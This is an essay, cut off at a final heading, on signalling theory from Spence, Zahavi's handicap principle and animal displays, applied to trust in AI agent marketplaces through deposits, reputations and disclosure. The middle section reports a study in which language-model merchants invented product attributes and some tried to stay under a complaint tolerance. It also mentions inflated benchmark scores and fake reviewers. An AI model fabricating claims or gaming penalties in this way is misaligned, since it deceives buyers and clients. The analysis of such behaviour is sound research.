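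The less productive type does not enrol if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must exceed 1. The more productive type enrols if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the types. At 1.5, the less productive applicant would keep only 0.5 by enrolling, while the more productive one keeps 1.25. Employers then find that every hire matches what they believed about graduates.

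The requirement separates the two types because education costs them different amounts. If it cost both types y, both would enrol when the requirement was below 1 and neither would when it was above 1, so no requirement, however high, could separate them. More generally, if a unit of education costs the less productive type a₁ and the more productive type a₂, the requirements that separate them lie between 1/a₁ and 1/a₂. That range shrinks to nothing as the costs become equal.

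Employers can also keep an education requirement that doesn't help them tell applicants apart. Suppose half the applicants are of each type, and employers pay 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to everyone else. After education costs, the less productive type keeps 1.1 and the more productive type keeps 1.3. Both are better off than with 1, so everyone enrols. Graduates then produce 1.5 on average, as employers expected, so no employer has a reason to drop the requirement.

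A requirement that sorts applicants correctly can still leave both types worse off than having no signal. Without one, employers in the evenly divided market would pay everyone 1.5. With a requirement of 1.1, the more productive type keeps 1.45, and raising the requirement to 1.9 cuts that to 1.05 without sorting applicants any better. The more productive type can gain from signalling only if it is a minority. If it makes up one fifth of applicants, for example, the common wage without signals is 1.2, so the more productive type is better off keeping 1.45 under a requirement of 1.1.

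Spence also showed that two equally able groups can face different requirements indefinitely. If employers expect 1.1 units of education from productive men and 1.9 from productive women, productive people in each group meet their own group's requirement, and employers never see a hiring result that contradicts their beliefs. A marketplace that demanded more evidence from providers in one country than in another could keep doing so for the same reason.

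### Peacocks and the handicap principle

Two years after Spence's paper, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar explanation for animal displays. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces how the idea developed. Zahavi assumed that a peacock's long train endangers its owner and argued that peahens prefer it for that reason. A male that has survived with a long train has passed what Zahavi called "a kind of test imposed on the individual". A peahen would do better with an equally strong male without the burden, but she cannot recognise him. Zahavi later extended the idea to all signals and argued that their wastefulness makes them reliable.

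Other biologists objected that offspring inherit the burden along with the quality. In early mathematical models, peahens did not gain enough to make up for this, at least when males grew the train regardless of their condition. Richard Dawkins remarked that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with one leg and one eye. A burdensome trait can spread if its benefits outweigh the burden, but that is different from spreading because of the burden.

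In 1977 Zahavi suggested that males adjust their displays to their condition, and in 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model of this idea. In the model, a male knows his own quality and chooses how large a signal to make, while a female sees only the signal and estimates his quality from it. He benefits from a higher estimate, but a larger signal reduces his chance of survival, and reduces it more if he is weak. Each male enlarges his signal until any further increase would do him more harm than good. Stronger males reach that point at a larger signal, so a female can infer quality from size. An interview in the archive Web of Stories compares the signal to an engagement ring, because a better suitor can afford a more expensive one without ruining himself.

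Spence's numbers can illustrate this too. Let quality q be anything from 1 to 2, let a male gain whatever quality the female attributes to him, and let a signal of size s cost him s/q. The following rule is then an equilibrium:

s = (q² − 1)/2

A male of quality q that sends the signal of a male of quality x ends up with x − (x² − 1)/(2q). This is largest when x = q, so he does best by sending his own signal. The best male sends a signal of 1.5, loses 0.75 by sending it and ends up with 1.25. The weakest sends no signal and ends up with 1. If he copied the best male, he would lose 1.5 and end up with 0.5.

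Grafen concluded that honest signalling can evolve whenever the conditions of the handicap principle hold, and that those conditions hold wherever honest signalling exists. Many biologists took this to mean that Zahavi had been right.

### Honest senders need not pay

The weakest male in the example doesn't copy the best male because he would lose 1.5 by doing so. The 0.75 that the best male loses deters nobody. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, used this distinction to show that animals can signal honestly without losing anything. In their simplest model, an animal loses nothing by signalling any quality up to its true one, but dies if it signals more. Every animal then signals its true quality and loses nothing.

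A penalty milder than death can also keep signals honest. Suppose, as before, that senders gain whatever quality receivers attribute to them, but a sender that exaggerates loses three times the excess, while other claims carry no penalty. A sender of quality 1.2 that claims 1.5 gains an extra 0.3 and loses 0.9. Every sender therefore does best by telling the truth, and none incurs the penalty. Any multiple above one would have the same effect.

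The penalty must deter small lies as well as large ones. In Kartik's model, nearly every sender exaggerates because the smallest lies carry almost no penalty. Lachmann and colleagues found that the penalty must rise abruptly just beyond the truth if honest senders are to lose very little by signalling. Such signals need to be precise, because a receiver's mistake can penalise an honest sender. If a receiver misreads an honest claim of 1.2 as 1.3 and applies the penalty rate above, the sender loses 0.3 despite telling the truth.

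Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, generalised the result. They divide a signal's cost into two parts. The first depends only on the sender's quality and is the same whichever signal the sender chooses. The second depends on how far the signal departs from the honest one, and only this part affects the choice between signals. Honest signals may therefore have a high cost, no cost or even a benefit, without any effect on whether honesty is stable. For example, giving every sender 0.1 for making a claim, true or false, would not tempt any of them to lie. The two parts are harder to separate when costs and benefits are multiplied together, as survival and mating success are, but they show that cost-free and beneficial honest signals can exist in that case too.

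On their account, Grafen's costly signals follow from the additional assumptions that larger signals always cost more and that the weakest sender sends no signal and bears no cost. Both assumptions hold in the ring example, where every male but the weakest bears a cost. Without them, it no longer follows that an honest signal must be a handicap.

Field evidence also counts against the handicap principle. Számadó and colleagues cite findings that chicks' begging calls cost much less than biologists had assumed, and that peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones. The peacock finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because comparing males doesn't show how fast each would take off without his train. An experiment can vary the cost of honest signals separately from the cost of false ones, as Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) did with people in a laboratory in *Condition-dependent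 trade-offs maintain honest signalling*. Their results favoured the cost of false signals as the explanation for honesty.

Defenders of costly signalling reply that it explains why honesty evolves, and that a physical constraint on lying is only one mechanism that can produce honesty. This reply holds if "costly" refers to the cost of cheating, a reading Grafen's mathematics supports, but not if it refers to the cost of honest signals, which is what Zahavi meant. Penn and Számadó argue that the dispute is about more than words, because the confusion led researchers to spend years measuring the costs of honest signals, which could not settle the question.

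Defenders of the handicap principle have a better case where natural conditions limit the form a signal's costs can take. If begging attracts hawks to a nest whether or not the chick is hungry, even a hungry chick takes a risk by begging. Lachmann and colleagues accept that honest signals must be costly under such conditions. Handicaps are therefore possible, but it was a mistake to treat them as the general rule. A client that knows only that a provider spent heavily on a signal still has to find out what a worse provider would have spent on the same signal.

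### Faces that rivals can check

Lachmann and colleagues expect signals to place little burden on the sender where the parties' interests agree or where receivers can verify the claim, and a heavy burden elsewhere. A male sparrow, for example, shows his fighting ability with a patch of black feathers that is almost no burden to him. A rival that doubts the patch can come closer or start a fight, and sparrows attack birds that overstate their strength. In their account, a peacock needs a burdensome train because a peahen cannot check his genes before she mates, and by the time his offspring reveal them it is too late to punish him.

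The evidence on sparrows is disputed, but paper wasps are a clearer case. A young colony can have about ten queens, whose yellow faces have black markings that range from one smooth spot to several wavy ones. Tibbetts and Dale (2004), in *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, found that females with more broken patterns were larger and more dominant. Growing a few more spots seems to take very few resources, so the researchers looked for a social penalty.

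According to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, Tibbetts used model-aircraft paint to make some wasps' facial patterns either more or less broken, and painted other wasps without changing their patterns. Tibbetts and Dale then staged contests between wasps that had never met. Winners were considerably more aggressive toward losers with altered patterns than toward losers with unaltered ones. Both groups of losers had paint on their faces, so the smell or feel of the paint cannot explain the difference.

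Tibbetts later tested whether wasps object to the face itself or to a mismatch between face and behaviour. Scientific American's *Paper Wasps Punish Phonies* describes how she gave some wasps the face of a stronger fighter and gave some a hormone that made them more aggressive, then set them against unaltered strangers in two-hour duels. Any treatment that broke the usual link between face and fighting ability disrupted the wasps' normal interactions. Science Focus' *Paper wasps punish rivals with poker faces* reports a further experiment, in which bluffers suffered physiological effects as well as social ones.

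These results show that a false face puts a wasp at a disadvantage, but not that this disadvantage alone keeps faces honest. *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* found that facial patterns varied substantially among six populations. The patterns were associated with parasites and temperature, and only weakly with body size. How a wasp develops may therefore limit which face it can have, and a pattern that signals strength in one place may be ordinary in another.

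One species of cooperative fish signals with a stripe on its face that can change from moment to moment. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports that fish with artificially darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish with artificially paled stripes received 1.5 times as much. Other fish thus punished inaccurate signals in both directions.

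This kind of enforcement works only if receivers can discover the truth soon enough to respond and are willing to risk a fight. The buyers in the Gemini tool markets never learned that a tool had failed, so they could not respond.

### A roar that can be stretched, up to a point

Spence used the word "index" for characteristics that an applicant cannot change, such as age, but biologists use it for a signal that nobody can fake. The roar of a red deer is one of the best-known examples. Rival stags begin a contest by roaring at each other, and *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* explains that each uses the other's roars to decide whether to fight or leave.

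Loud, long roars are tiring, so volume and duration are best understood as costly signals of strength and motivation. The index of size is in the resonances of the roar, which depend on the length of the vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips. To a first approximation, the tract acts as a tube closed at one end, and its resonances are evenly spaced:

spacing = speed of sound / (2 × length of the tract)

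Closer spacing between the resonances in a stag's roar indicates a bigger animal, because larger stags tend to have longer vocal tracts and longer tracts space the resonances closer together. With sound travelling at 350 metres a second in warm, moist air, the resonances are 350 hertz apart in a 50 cm tract and 250 hertz apart in a 70 cm tract. In 2005 the zoologist David Reby and colleagues tested whether stags use this cue by playing them roars edited to simulate larger or smaller rivals. The stags roared more in reply to the "larger" rivals.

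They also stretched their own vocal tracts further. A stag pulls his larynx down his neck as he roars, which makes him sound larger, until the breastbone stops it. Stags with longer necks have more room to do this, so the limit is tied to body size.

Suppose a large stag has a vocal tract of 50 cm at rest, a smaller one has 45 cm, and each can stretch his by 40%. If only the smaller stag stretches, his tract reaches 63 cm and he sounds like the larger animal. If both stretch fully, the larger stag's tract reaches 70 cm, the formant spacings are 250 hertz for him and about 278 for the smaller stag, and the larger stag again sounds larger. A stag that didn't stretch would only put himself at a disadvantage, so everyone exaggerates, as in Kartik's model, and a listener used to full roars can allow for it. The index remains useful because the breastbone limits stretching, so stags differ much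 less in how far they can stretch than they otherwise would.

### Cheap signals that are sometimes false

Fully honest signals can burden senders so much that both sides would be better off without them, as in Spence's evenly divided market. According to Quanta Magazine (2013), Carl Bergstrom and colleagues found the same problem in biological models in 1997, which made it hard to explain how such signals evolved. To solve this, Kevin Zollman, Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger proposed in 2013 that signals can keep most senders honest even when the burden is too small to deter every liar.

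Suppose half the agents offering to summarise contracts are capable, and a client hires an agent only if it is at least 80% sure that the agent is capable. Being hired is worth 1 to the agent. A detailed work sample costs a capable agent 0.1 to produce and an incapable one 0.3. Both costs are well below 1, so if clients always hired on the strength of a sample, every agent would produce one and samples would reveal nothing. But clients would then stop hiring, and producing samples would no longer pay. Between these extremes there is an equilibrium:

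- Every capable agent produces a sample, and so does one in four incapable agents.
- Clients hire 30% of the agents with samples and none of the others.

Of the agents with samples, 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80%, are capable, so clients are indifferent between hiring them and not. An incapable agent that produces a sample has a 30% chance of earning 1, which exactly covers its cost of 0.3, so it does equally well on average without one. A capable agent keeps 0.2 on average.

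The sample has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the client's confidence from 50% to 80%, even though one sample in five comes from an incapable agent. But capable agents receive the whole benefit of this information. The client gains nothing on average from acting on it, because at 80% confidence the expected loss from a bad hire cancels the expected gain from a good one.

Raising the cost of faking a sample leads clients to hire more of the agents that provide one, but it doesn't reduce cheating until faking costs more than the job is worth. If faking a sample cost an incapable agent 0.6 of the job's value, clients would hire 60% of the agents with samples, and one in four incapable agents would still fake one. That share depends on how sure clients need to be that an agent is capable before they hire it.

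Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, tested whether such mixtures would evolve. They simulated a game in which a chick can beg whether or not it needs food and a parent decides whether to feed it. They ran 1,000 random versions of the game, each from 1,000 random starting populations. Where begging harmed the chick enough to sustain full honesty, honest begging was still an unlikely result, and in almost half of the versions hardly any populations reached it. Where begging did less harm, the partly honest mixture evolved significantly more often. The mixture was also easily the more common result when chicks had both a more harmful and a less harmful signal. It did best when the harm was low but not close to zero, since parents hardly ever respond to a signal that does the chick almost no harm.

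Other simulations gave similar results. Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, found that even in Spence's own model full separation is unlikely to emerge, while partly informative mixtures play an important role. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, found that such mixtures could arise and persist in simulations that included chance events.

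Examples from nature are rare. Carnegie Mellon University describes one in the white-necked jacobin, a hummingbird in which some females have the colourful plumage of males. Other hummingbirds attack these females less, so they get better access to nectar. If every female looked like a male, the plumage would no longer deter attacks, so the population seems to settle on a mixture in which some females mimic males and rivals sometimes believe them. The researchers fitted this account to behavioural data collected earlier, so it still needs a direct test.

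### What would it cost to fake?

These cases suggest two questions to ask about any signal. What would a sender without the quality lose by producing it, and who imposes that loss? If the sender would lose more than it would gain from being believed, receivers can rely on the signal, provided that senders with the quality gain more than they lose. If the sender would lose less than it would gain, but more than a sender with the quality loses, receivers should expect a mixture of true and false signals. If both kinds of sender lose the same and gain the same, the signal is worthless, however large the loss. The second question matters because the loss can disappear. Lachmann and colleagues point out that senders are always under pressure to find easier ways to produce a signal, but cannot reduce a penalty that receivers control.

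**Polished writing** fails on both counts. A clear, well-organised legal summary probably used to take a poor lawyer more effort than a good one, so it was some evidence of the author's ability. That extra effort came only from the difficulty of writing, most of which language models have removed. The incapable agent in the contract example wrote fluent prose as easily as a capable one would have. Good writing is now very little evidence that a provider is capable, though clumsy writing may still count against it.

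**A long track record** can be very hard to fake if clients have checked the results. Suppose a capable agent gets 95% of jobs right, an incapable one gets 60% right, and errors are independent. The chance of a perfect record after five jobs is 77% for the capable agent and 8% for the incapable one. After twenty jobs, the chances are 36% and about 1 in 27,000. An incapable provider that opens 100 accounts will almost certainly have at least one with a perfect record after five jobs each, but the chance is below 0.4% after twenty. Clients' checks create most of the difficulty, and a registry can add to it by making new accounts expensive. Imitators can easily inflate version numbers and download counts because these involve no such checks. Even a genuine record is weak evidence of intentions, as the Postmark case showed.

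A deposit that the provider forfeits when a job goes wrong works like education in Spence's model. Suppose a job earns the provider 2, and a capable agent fails at 5% of jobs while an incapable one fails at 40%. If the client notices every failure, a deposit of D costs the capable agent an average of 0.05D per job and the incapable one 0.4D, so any deposit between 5 and 40 attracts only the capable agent. If the client notices only a quarter of failures, the deposit has to be between 20 and 160. Whoever holds the deposit imposes the cost, so how well it works depends on how well they can recognise failures.

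A non-refundable listing fee is different because both agents pay the same amount. Cronk observes in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena* that not every cost a signaller bears keeps it honest. The fee can still separate the agents if the capable one has more to gain from listing. If the capable agent keeps a client for twenty jobs and earns 40, while the incapable one loses the client after one job and earns 2, any fee between those amounts would deter only the incapable agent.

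**A passed test** comes closest to the stag's roar, because the difficulty of the task itself makes it hard to fake. But providers can inflate their scores by training on published questions, much as stags lower their larynxes to sound bigger. If all providers did this to the same extent, the scores would be too high but the ranking might still be right. However, a stag can lower its larynx only as far as its breastbone, and nothing similar limits how much more one provider can inflate its scores than another. With enough preparation, an incapable agent can memorise every answer to a public test. Using new, private questions restores a limit, as long as the agent that answers them is the one that will do the work.

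## A marketplace that punishes complaints without knowing the truth

A penalty can keep sellers honest only if someone discovers their false claims. A marketplace with hundreds of thousands of products can't test them all, but it does receive complaints from buyers. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty based only on those complaints and tests it on language models that wrote listings in a simulated market.

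### Merchants that invented attributes

The researchers built the market from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each merchant agent saw its rivals' current listings and some of a product's true attributes, then wrote its own listing. The fabrication rate is the share of attributes added by the merchant that appear nowhere in the product's full catalogue entry. The merchants ran on Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which are all older than the models in the Apify tool market.

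In a first test, the prompt told merchants to list only attributes that the product had, but also pressed them to beat their competitors. The fabrication rate was still 63% to 80%. Across six wordings of the honesty instruction, it ranged from 43% to 93%. A warning about complaints and penalties helped most, but only with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which still fabricated at rates of 48% and 43%.

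These prompts contained conflicting orders. One version called beating competitors the merchant's "ONLY objective", and another told it to "ignore generic disclaimers". The rates therefore show which order the models followed, but are weaker evidence of how they would respond to a plain request for accuracy. Such a request made Gemini's sellers far more accurate in the tool market, where the prompt did not contradict it.

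### How the penalty works

The platform sees only the share of buyers who complain, D. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. After each round, the platform lowers the seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The tolerance τ protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. In the simulation, 5% of satisfied buyers complain, and the platform ignores complaint rates up to 7.5%. A real platform could estimate its rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

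The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty more severe for sellers with better reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. They set λ at about 3.6, which corresponds to a misled buyer being 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about a top-rated one. This figure comes from their assumptions, not from data on real buyers. The platform chooses the last term, c, which sets the overall strength of the penalty.

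Suppose a seller has a reputation of 0.8 and 20% of its buyers complain. The excess over the tolerance is 0.20 − 0.075 = 0.125, and the severity is 1 + 3.6 × 0.8 = 3.88, so the penalty is 0.485c. If c is 1, the seller's reputation falls from 0.8 to about 0.32, or from four stars to about one and a half. A seller with a reputation of 0.2 would lose only 0.215 at the same complaint rate, and a seller with a 7% complaint rate would lose nothing. Reputations also recover a little each round.

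The extra severity makes up for only some of the missing complaints, because the platform subtracts the tolerance first. Suppose a lie makes 46% of buyers complain about a seller with no reputation but only 10% complain about a top-rated one. The excesses over the tolerance are 0.385 and 0.025, so even with 4.6 times the severity, the top-rated seller's penalty is 0.115c, compared with 0.385c for the other seller.

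Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under three established reputation methods, 91% under a flat penalty with no tolerance, and 89% under the same rule without its tolerance. The rule also scored best with all four models on a measure that combines misled buyers and honest sales lost.

A seller that knew the complaint rate the marketplace tolerates could try to stay just under it. If 30% of misled buyers and 5% of satisfied ones complain, such a seller could invent a tenth of the attributes it adds without ever being penalized. Models told to try this misjudged the limit, fabricated at rates of 47% to 77% and lost their reputations. But the rule fails against any liar if misled buyers complain barely more often than the marketplace tolerates.

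### A penalty that needed a reminder

Yang and colleagues also tested whether merchants became more honest because lying cost them sales. They compared four groups:

- Lying was free, because the platform kept reputations high whatever the merchants wrote.
- Lying was free, and merchants sometimes received an irrelevant note about the organisation of their listings.
- The penalty applied, and merchants received the irrelevant note.
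- The penalty applied, and merchants received a note saying that their reputation and sales had fallen after a change they had made.

The irrelevant note changed the fabrication rate by at most four percentage points, and adding the penalty to it made almost no difference. Fabrication was lower in the fourth group than in the second by 57 points for Gemma and 62 for Llama, the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. These figures are for a version of the note that stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run. When the note appeared only after a fall in reputation, merchants went back to inventing attributes once their reputations recovered.

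The researchers conclude that the merchants were protecting their sales and not just complying with an instruction. But the note also told merchants what to do. Its shorter version ends "Reverse that specific change this round." No group received this note when lying carried no penalty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing sales from the effect of the instruction. In another test, fabrication stayed near 50% when merchants had a standing explanation of how false claims lead to lost sales, compared with 6% to 31% when they received the note. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between experiencing a loss and reading about one, but the explanation also lacked the note's instruction to change something.

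A platform could send such a note itself, though the seller's owner controls the agent's prompt and could tell it to ignore the note. Even if the merchants never reacted, the penalty would protect some buyers by sending them to sellers with better reputations. The experiment doesn't show how many buyers this alone would protect, because every merchant in the penalty comparison received the note.

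A formula generated the complaints in this market, and every merchant kept the same identity. In a real market, a rival can complain about something it never bought, and a seller can start again under a new name.

### Why newcomers have to pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what happens when new names are free. In its model, traders meet in random pairs each round. Each gets 1 if both are honest and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before. After each round, some traders leave for good and newcomers replace them.

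When names are permanent, traders can keep everyone honest by welcoming newcomers and punishing anyone who has just cheated. But if new names are free, a trader can cheat, gain an extra point, and return under a new name to be welcomed again. Newcomers therefore have to do worse than established traders, by enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

One way to achieve this is for established traders to cheat newcomers some of the time, while newcomers stay honest and put up with it. Suppose a tenth of traders leave each round, and established traders cheat newcomers with probability q. A trader that cheats and changes its name has a 90% chance of being in the next round. There it will probably meet an established trader and lose 2 points with probability q. One time in ten it will meet another newcomer, and miss the extra point that an established trader would have taken with probability q.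 Its expected loss is

0.9 × (0.9 × 2q + 0.1 × q) = 1.71q,

which outweighs the extra point if q is above about 58%. Traders then earn about 5% less on average than they would if everyone were honest. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better in a large market where people occasionally make mistakes. Distrust of newcomers is thus a cost of free names, even when nearly all the newcomers are honest.

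In practice, newcomers can instead accept lower prices, as new sellers on eBay may have to, and a new agent could charge less for its first jobs. An entry fee also works, but a fee high enough to deter a seller with a lot to gain from cheating may keep out small honest sellers. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person only one name per marketplace, using encryption so that it never learns which name belongs to whom. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to identify the person or company in charge, since one company can run thousands of agents.

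The complaint-based penalty needs this kind of protection because a merchant with one star would open a new account unless new accounts started with one star or fewer. The rule is most lenient to sellers with low reputations.

### Enough future business to lose

A lasting name deters cheating only if its owner expects to earn enough from it. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model a seller that earns a fee f on each dollar clients entrust to it, and could instead steal a share θ of that dollar. If each period's income is worth β times the income of the period before, a steady stream of fees is worth f/(1 − β). When reputation changes slowly and a cheat can't return, the seller stays honest if

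f/(1 − β) > θ.

In the simulations, f is 6% and θ is 70%, so β has to be above about 0.91. This is a much stricter requirement than the one-half chance of another round that kept Susan and Roberto working hard. A seller that expects few further clients has a low β.

The amount of business cancels out of this condition because it multiplies both sides. A better reputation brings a seller more fees in future, but also more money to steal today. Gatta and colleagues show that when β is too low, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. If a seller can return cheaply under a new name, it needs even more future business to stay honest.

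### Ratings from people who never bought anything

A reputation system also needs honest reviewers. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for listing agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company runs. It provides separate registries for agents' identities, clients' ratings and independent checks. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification acknowledges that it cannot guarantee that advertised capabilities work, and that fake reviewers can inflate an agent's reputation.

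In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined records of more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Owners cannot rate their own agents from the same account, but they can open another. Depending on the blockchain, 59% to 91% of reviewers had accounts first funded by a source they shared with other reviewers. This suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. On Base, the blockchain with the most ratings, 87% of rated agents would have no ratings left without these reviewers.

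The registry's built-in score is an average, and individual ratings can be enormous. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, but one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Even if ratings were capped at 100, one more top rating would lift the median agent's score above 90. Submitting a rating costs between $0.0027 and $0.055. Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting only ratings tied to a real transaction, and suggest that reviewers put down a deposit, which they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating.

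The complaint-based penalty has the same weakness. Suppose an honest seller has 1,000 buyers, of whom 50 complain by mistake. A rival could push the complaint rate above the 7.5% tolerance by making 28 purchases and complaining about each, or to 20% by doing the same with 188. Because the penalty rises with reputation, this attack would hurt the best-rated honest sellers most. Buyers can also fail to report real problems. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative feedback when it was warranted, because users were withholding it, apparently for fear of retaliation.

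Another approach limits how much a false reputation can cost. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a network in which each agent extends a limited amount of trust, in money, to agents it has dealt with. A buyer can pay a stranger only if a chain of these links has enough unused trust to cover the payment. If honest agents have extended an attacker $20 of trust in total, they can have at most $20 at risk with it at one time, even if it creates 10,000 identities. A new provider pays a fee to get its first link.

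A bad review uses up the trust along the chain, so a malicious buyer could try to exhaust the trust between honest agents. The system therefore lets a buyer gain trust only by paying honest providers and giving them good reviews. If chains have at most five links, a buyer can destroy at most four dollars of trust between honest agents for each dollar it pays honest providers. The system limits losses, but it doesn't show whether a provider can do the job.

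### How large a deposit has to be

If a seller has too little future business to lose, a marketplace can require a deposit that the seller forfeits when someone proves a claim false. Suppose a false claim earns the seller an extra G, the chance that someone proves it false is p, and the deposit is D. Lying doesn't pay if

p × D > G.

With a gain of 2 and a 10% chance of detection, the deposit has to be above 20. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a system for governing agent economies. At one of the system's levels of checking, the estimated chance of detection is 33% to 67%, so the deposit would have to be about 1.5 to 3 times the gain.

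The gain from a false claim must include every sale it brings before anyone exposes it. A deposit of 20 would deter a lie that earns 2 once, but not one that earns 2 from each of thirty clients before the first check.

Honest sellers may also lose deposits by mistake. *BE-CTDE* (2026), which uses deposits when training groups of agents, multiplies the deposit by the difference between a cheat's chance of losing it and an honest agent's. If the chances are 10% and 4%, the deposit has to be above 33 to deter a gain of 2 from cheating. An honest seller then loses an average of 1.33 each time, and will leave if it earns less than that. This is a strong reason to require proof, and not just a high complaint rate, before confiscating a deposit.

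Requiring sellers to lock up a deposit is expensive too. In Gatta and colleagues' model, with the values above and a re-entry cost of 5% of the busiest seller's turnover, a deposit of about 59% of the money entrusted to that seller would remove any immediate gain from stealing, assuming a thief always loses the deposit. If locking up money costs 5% of its value per period, the required deposit rises to about 62%, and locking it up costs an honest seller about half of their 6% fee.

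### Deposits in agent markets in 2026

Agent markets already record reputations on a large scale, but in the first half of 2026 deposits were still mostly being proposed or tested. ERC-8004 leaves the handling of forfeited deposits to outside services, which could report their checks in its third registry. Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of that registry on the main blockchains by mid-May.

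A companion proposal, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), instead locks the client's payment in a contract until an evaluator approves the work. If the evaluator rejects it, the client gets the money back and the provider loses only the cost of the work, which may be tiny for an incapable agent. If a bad summary costs 0.05 to produce, the price is 2, and the evaluator wrongly approves 30% of bad work, the agent earns an average of 0.55 per attempt. A deposit of 0.80, forfeited on rejection, would turn this into a small average loss.

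Developers have proposed adding such deposits. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, the developer of AgentBond objects that agents have "no skin in the game" and describes a bond that goes to the client if the agent fails. In the discussion of *ERC-8004*, AgentChain's developers describe a system in which the worker locks up collateral, anyone can dispute the result, and the loser forfeits money. One evaluator reported in the *ERC-8183* discussion (2026) that it had put up its own deposit on a test network in April.

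ERC-8183 allows the client to act as its own evaluator, so a dishonest client can already reject good work and take its money back. If the client also received the deposit, it would profit from doing so. To address this, AgentBond has three reviewers examine the work and decide a dispute by majority, which means trusting the reviewers instead of the client.

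## Spending a limited budget on checks

Reputations, penalties and deposits all depend on someone discovering false claims. Checking takes time and money, so a client wants to check as little as it safely can. If sellers can prove what they say, the good ones will offer the evidence themselves, and the client may not have to check much.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. The seller may disclose as little as it likes but can't lie, since buyers can count the apples afterwards and enforce a guarantee. If the seller labels a box "at least six", a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. By the same reasoning, a buyer should presume that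 an unlabeled box is empty.

### When silence is bad news

Suppose a job done by an agent is worth 1, 2 or 3 to a client, depending on the agent's quality, and the three quality levels are equally common. Clients pay an agent what they expect its work to be worth. Every agent has a test result that reveals its level. The agent can show the result for free but can't forge it.

If nobody shows a result, every agent earns 2. The best agents can earn 3 by showing theirs, so they do. The silent agents are then worth 1.5 on average, so the middle ones gain by showing their results and earning 2. Only the worst agents stay silent, so clients pay a silent agent 1. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version in which the buyer assumes that anything the seller withholds is unfavourable. He calls this attitude "extreme skepticism".

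The proof requires that buyers can tell when a seller is withholding something. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If an agent has ten benchmark scores and its listing has room for three, a client that reads 95, 93 and 90 should assume the other seven are 90 or lower, but it can do this only if it knows there are ten scores.

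Showing evidence can also cost something. Let P be what clients pay a silent agent. An agent worth x that has to spend c on proving it will do so if

x − c ≥ P,

and P must equal the average worth of the agents that stay silent. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, use this rule to combine two older explanations of silence. In one, proof has a fixed cost. In the other, which comes from Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, some senders have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. For them, c is in effect infinite.

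At a cost of 0.6, the best agents still show their results, because they keep 2.4 instead of the 2 they would get by staying silent. The middle agents would keep only 1.4, less than the 1.5 they get by staying silent, so unravelling stops there. A cost of 0.4 would not have stopped it. Even 0.6 allows a second equilibrium, in which clients assume that every silent agent is worth 1. The middle agents then pay to show their results, which makes the clients' assumption correct. Bertomeu and colleagues also find that a positive cost doesn't always prevent full disclosure, although their method for choosing between equilibria favours the one that pays silent agents most.

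Now suppose that showing a result is free, but half the agents at every level have never taken the test and can't prove that they haven't. The best and middle agents that have results show them. The worst ones stay silent, and because clients can't tell them from the untested agents, they pay every silent agent 1.75. That is 0.75 more than the worst agents' work is worth, but less than the 2 that an untested agent's work is worth on average. If only one agent in ten were untested, clients would pay a silent agent 1.25.

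Neither MCP nor A2A has a field for reliability, so a missing figure may only mean that nobody asked for one. If a registry added the field and offered a cheap standard test, an empty field would be suspicious. Providers might respond by testing less thoroughly. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) studies senders that must pay to acquire their evidence and finds that unravelling can discourage them from acquiring it. A receiver can therefore be better off when certification costs the sender something.

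### People trust silence too much

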